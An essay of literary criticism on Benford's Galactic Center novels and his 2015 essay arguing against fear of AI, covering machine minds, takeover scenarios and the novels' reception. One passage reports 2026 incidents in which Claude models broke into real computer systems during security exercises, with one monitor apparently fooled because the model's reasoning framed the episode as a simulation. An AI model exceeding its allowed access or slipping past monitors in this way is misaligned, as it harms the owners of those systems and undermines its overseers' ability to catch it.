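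Benford had reasons for not making the Mantis completely incomprehensible. Malmgren's *Self and Other in SF* begins with a line from Benford's essay "Effing the Ineffable", in which he says that science fiction's crucial contribution is to render the alien and make the reader experience it. Readers can't experience much of a being if none of its actions make sense to them, so the Mantis needs to be familiar enough to hold a conversation, though still strange enough that the conversation goes wrong.

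### "A Hunger for the Infinite"

In the 1999 novella, Benford tried to portray such a mind from the inside. He wrote it for *Far Horizons*, an anthology for which Robert Silverberg invited eleven science fiction writers to return to worlds they had already created. The novella also appeared in a later edition of *Tides of Light* and received a Locus nomination for best novelette, according to Author Wars' *A Hunger for the Infinite*. It opens with the sentence "Death came in on sixteen legs," which OverDrive quotes in its description of the *Companion*.

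West particularly appreciated the machine's non-linear point of view, which is hard to write because prose puts one word after another. This point of view suits an anthology intelligence. A mind with many bodies would be looking at many things at once, and some of its parts would remember events from ages before the others existed. Such a mind might see a person, who has one body and tells one story in order, as a very small sample.

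Silver, in *Far Horizons*, was surprised by the novella's treatment of art, which covers both the mechanical and the fleshly side of Benford's universe. Benford returned to the subject from the machine's side after twelve years, which makes it harder to dismiss the Mantis's art as a polite name for torture, though the art is no better for the people in it. Humans and mechs both struggle to understand each other, but only the mechs can take the other's minds apart to see how they work.

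## Whether the novels were meant as a warning about AI

Benford told people in 2015 not to be afraid of AI, though he had written about murderous machines for more than twenty years and it would be natural to read the novels as a warning. *Fear Not The AI* (Benford, 2015), his response when the website Edge asked scientists and writers what they thought about machines that think, called Frankenstein an enduring but misleading icon. It also gave several reasons to expect better of real AI, though most of them look different when compared with the novels.

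### Inspection and defensive software

His first reason is that frightened people are careful. Anyone who builds an AI that can act in the physical world will face sceptical inspectors, field trials and a period of limited use, and he expected these to stop a dangerous program before it did harm. He thought a smart designer could reduce to zero the chance that a self-driving car would suddenly decide to kill its passenger. This argument depends on people being afraid, which fits poorly with the essay's title, because inspectors who took his advice and stopped being afraid would presumably inspect less.

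Nobody in the novels has the chance to inspect the Mechs, which controlled the galactic centre long before humans arrived. The Bishops come closest when Killeen reads the memory of a Crafter he has just destroyed.

Benford was right that AI would get a lot of inspection, but he was too confident that inspectors would notice the problem in time. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The company had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. Its checks before release had not revealed misbehaviour this serious. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four cases, which dated from January and came to light only in August. Anthropic went on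 to search some 481 million transcripts. It also found that one kind of monitor would have missed the worst case, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the whole episode as a simulation. Its newer live monitors do catch such behaviour, and it found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise.

His second argument is about software that attacks other software. He says he invented the first computer virus in 1969. According to the Libertarian Futurist Society's *Happy birthday, Gregory Benford* (2026), he also wrote the first story about one, "The Scarred Man", based on a virus he had spread himself. In the Edge essay, he expected successors of Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, to get into the routine operations of governments and companies unnoticed, and thought they might evolve there by chance. A program spread over many networks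 would be even harder to deal with, because someone who found one part might not be able to tell what larger whole it belonged to.

That is very close to the Bishops' trouble with the Mantis and its many bodies.

Benford argued that defensive software evolves too, and faster than viruses do. A stray virus changes at random, and only the lucky changes survive. Defenders can notice what works and deliberately build it into the next version. He called this Lamarckian, after the naturalist who thought that animals inherit traits their parents acquired. The argument works against programs that mutate by accident, but Benford also wrote that most sabotage programs would come from bad actors, who can deliberately improve their work too.

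On Snowglade the hunters have this advantage, since the Mechs can develop new machines to deal with human raids while the Bishops rely on old gear and stolen parts. In the final novel the humans gain the advantage and win the war with infectious codes hidden in the Bishops' genes. The codes get past every defence the Mechs have, although in the essay Benford expected defenders to contain this kind of weapon.

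### Hard to kill

Benford seems to have cared most about the argument that humans are ugly, ornery and mean but "damned hard to kill". They have outlasted predators, climate shocks and rival hominids over hundreds of thousands of years. He thought their hunting instincts survive in ball games, and compared soccer to running down a rabbit. An AI with ambitions to take over would have to fight humans in the material world, where he thought they had the advantage, and he bet that they would win.

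He had said much the same a year earlier, when an interviewer for *The Galactic Center Companion* (2014) asked whether our species would survive the wonders and terrors of this century. West reports that Benford answered "Sure, easily" and used the same phrase about being hard to kill. The question wasn't specifically about AI, so the argument was probably a general conviction about people that he applied to AI.

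The novels support Benford's conviction that humans would survive, but only in a narrow sense. The Bishops are still running after six years through toughness and cunning, as he would expect. But they live "like vermin", as the Los Angeles Times review put it, on Snowglade, a planet where the machines hold "all the technological aces". Someone who feared AI would also be right, since it is reasonable to fear living as the Bishops do.

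The claim about home ground fits the novels less well. On Snowglade, the material world mostly belongs to the Mechs. The Mantis doesn't even need to win a physical fight, because it can reach people through the electronics in their heads.

Benford had also given reasons to doubt this claim about real machines. In *The Coming of the Cyborgs*, a magazine column, Benford and the biologist Elisabeth Malartre (2002) predicted that robots would patrol offices at night, perform surgery and fight fires, and that after a decade or two they would be as unremarkable as computer screens. A few months later, in *Real Robots*, Benford (2002) wrote that robots would probably be the next major consumer good. If he was right, a hostile program could use many robots to act in the material world. He didn't discuss this in 2015, when he pictured AI as living among "computational abstractions".

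### Lost confidence and originality

Benford's one real worry was that people might lose confidence in themselves as machines overtook them, though he thought the danger was small. Software had already taken the jobs of middle managers, secretaries and truck-route planners, and in his view they were seldom crushed and mostly moved on. He thought an AI that outdid humans at the highest levels would be harder to live with, but in 2015 he saw this as a small, distant threat that might never arrive.

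The Bishops have lived with the Mechs' superior intelligence all their lives, and Brown describes a society that has fallen from great technological heights into "reactionary tribalism". But the Mechs' intelligence doesn't seem to be what depresses them. They grieve for their dead and for the Citadel. Killeen drinks too much and barely understands his own equipment, but he can still think flexibly enough to cope with an enemy that keeps changing its methods. Benford was arguably more hopeful in the novels than in the essay about how people would respond to smarter machines.

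His last argument concerns originality, which he called the really hard part of being smart. Nobody understands it even in humans, and he wrote that no AI had shown any. He suspected that creativity depends on the unconscious mind, and wondered whether an AI would need one too. He thought that perhaps neither clever programming nor random evolution could ever produce it. He would have liked to ask a machine to reconcile general relativity with quantum mechanics. He would not fear an AI that could do this, because he had some good questions to ask it.

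The claim that no AI has shown originality is now out of date. In December 2026 Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem, credited to an internal Claude model. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every well-behaved operator (a rule for transforming the points of a space) on an infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of that space into itself. The model constructed one that doesn't. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes how the site rebuilt the formal proof and ran it through three separate proof checkers. Antipov (2026), in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, contrasts the paper's five pages with a century of research.

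Like human mathematicians, the model had earlier work to build on, since mathematicians already had counterexamples for a broader class of spaces. After OpenAI announced a large batch of solutions in October, the mathematician Roman Sauer wrote that people in the field have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. One of his own had turned up in the solutions to two very different problems. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative". None of this settles Benford's question in physics, but the landscape did become clearer after eleven years, within the decade or two he had predicted.

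Long before the essay, Benford had imagined a machine capable of originality. The Mantis makes art that no human would have thought of and is willing to discuss it. When Killeen questions it, its answers give him no reason to be less afraid.

### Two different questions

The essay and the novels contradict each other less than their subjects suggest, because they mostly deal with different questions. Benford could consistently believe that a self-driving car is safe and that machines will inherit the galaxy. The essay is about software that people design, test and can still switch off. He wrote it when, as he remarked, it was hard to make an AI that passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. The Mechs are the product of billions of years in which machines outlasted the species that made them.

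The toughness argument is harder to confine to the near future, because it rests on human nature, which Benford doesn't expect to change much by the time of Snowglade, and because he offers it against any AI that wants to take over. In the novels he in effect tests the argument at length, and humanity barely survives. The essay is more cheerful than the novels partly because he left out what people might suffer and lose in order to survive.

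He doesn't seem to have revised the essay since. In a 2019 interview with Ward, he talked about the machines in the novels but not about the AI then in development. He called himself a "Heinlein optimist", after the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein, and said that too much modern thinking was a kind of nihilism, which he wasn't keen to let into his work. In his 2021 novel, *Shadows of Eternity*, according to its blurb, a librarian on the Moon has to talk to alien minds with "aggressive agendas", and the most intriguing messages in the library come from artificial intelligences. So he kept writing about dangerous alien machines after telling people not to fear the ones they were building. The science fiction news site File 770 reported that he had a stroke in December 2022, which may be why he has said little about the AI developed since.

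His earlier columns also count against reading the novels as a warning. In 2002 he and Malartre complained that stories of robot revolution and machine takeover make for simple plots and seldom explore the difficulties that real technology is likely to bring. The next month, in *A Cyborged World* (2002), they added that people had projected the agenda of revolutionaries onto androids and cyborgs. The Mechs aren't revolutionaries, at least towards humans, because they never served the people they hunt.

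But the same columnists thought realistic science fiction could be a valuable guide to coming changes. In 2015 Benford also called our fears "our best defense", and a novel that frightens its readers might make some of them better inspectors. He probably didn't write *Great Sky River* to warn anyone about AI, but by his own argument it could still be a useful warning.

### How readers took the books

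Most published discussion of the two novels treats them as adventure stories or as pictures of an alien world. Brown, who reviewed *Great Sky River* in 2018, ranks it among the best science fiction books of all time and finds the Mechs and their odd culture compelling and real. He traces the tradition of dangerous robots from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave robots their name, to the *Terminator* films, but he begins with Hercules and Odysseus. In his view, a storyteller makes a hero great by giving him a great enemy, and the Mechs are there to show what Killeen is capable of.

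Christian Sauvé was much less impressed. In *The Galactic Center Series, Gregory Benford*, he complained that *Great Sky River* follows the usual post-apocalyptic template, with "inconsistent enemies" and hoards of hidden technology, and that anyone who had seen *Mad Max* or *Terminator 2* would find the setup familiar. The *Terminator 2* comparison is a little unfair, because the film came out four years after the novel. He liked the fall through the planet in *Tides of Light* but advised readers to skim the chapters told by an alien, which contain most of the material about Quath.

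The complaint about inconsistency matters because it affects how seriously readers can take the Mechs as a picture of machine intelligence. The Mechs can dry out a planet but fail to catch a few hundred people on foot. Much of this makes sense if most Mechs have other work to do and the Mantis wants to keep some humans alive. But readers learn about the Mantis's interests late, and until then the machines must seem to fail because the plot needs them to. Sauvé has a point about the experience of reading the book, even if Benford had an explanation ready.

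George Slusser's *Gregory Benford* (2014) is the first full-length study of Benford's work. The publisher's description presents Benford as a model of hard science fiction, the kind that works out the consequences of real science. A reviewer for *Science Fiction Studies* said the book filled a "scandalous scholarly gap" and praised its account of how Benford conveys both the thrill and the terror of discovery. In that account, the terror comes more from science in general than from AI.

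The novels also found readers among people interested in the future of machines. In *Re: Universal Schelling points*, Sandberg (1997) recommended them on the Extropians mailing list, whose members hoped to use technology to overcome human limits. The discussion was about Schelling points, places where people would expect to find one another without having arranged it, and Sandberg had brought up the galactic centre. He explained that everyone in the books gathers there because engineers can draw immense energy from the black hole. He called the Mechs a "metacivilization" of robots and AI. He recommended the series especially for its beautiful descriptions of alien life and physics, and didn't suggest that anyone should take it as a forecast.

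Alex Tolley came closer to doing so in *Distinguishing Between Biological and Machine Civilization Techno-signatures* (2020), published on Centauri Dreams, a site about interstellar exploration. He asked how a machine civilization would search the galaxy for others of its kind, and cited Benford's novels as an example of a future where humans survive "like mice in a human world" while the machines try to get rid of them. Tolley didn't expect robots to displace people on Earth in the foreseeable future. He thought robots would reach the stars before humans because they cope better with radiation and long journeys. He also thought humans who followed might find the good places taken by machines that saw them as parasites and didn't want to house them.
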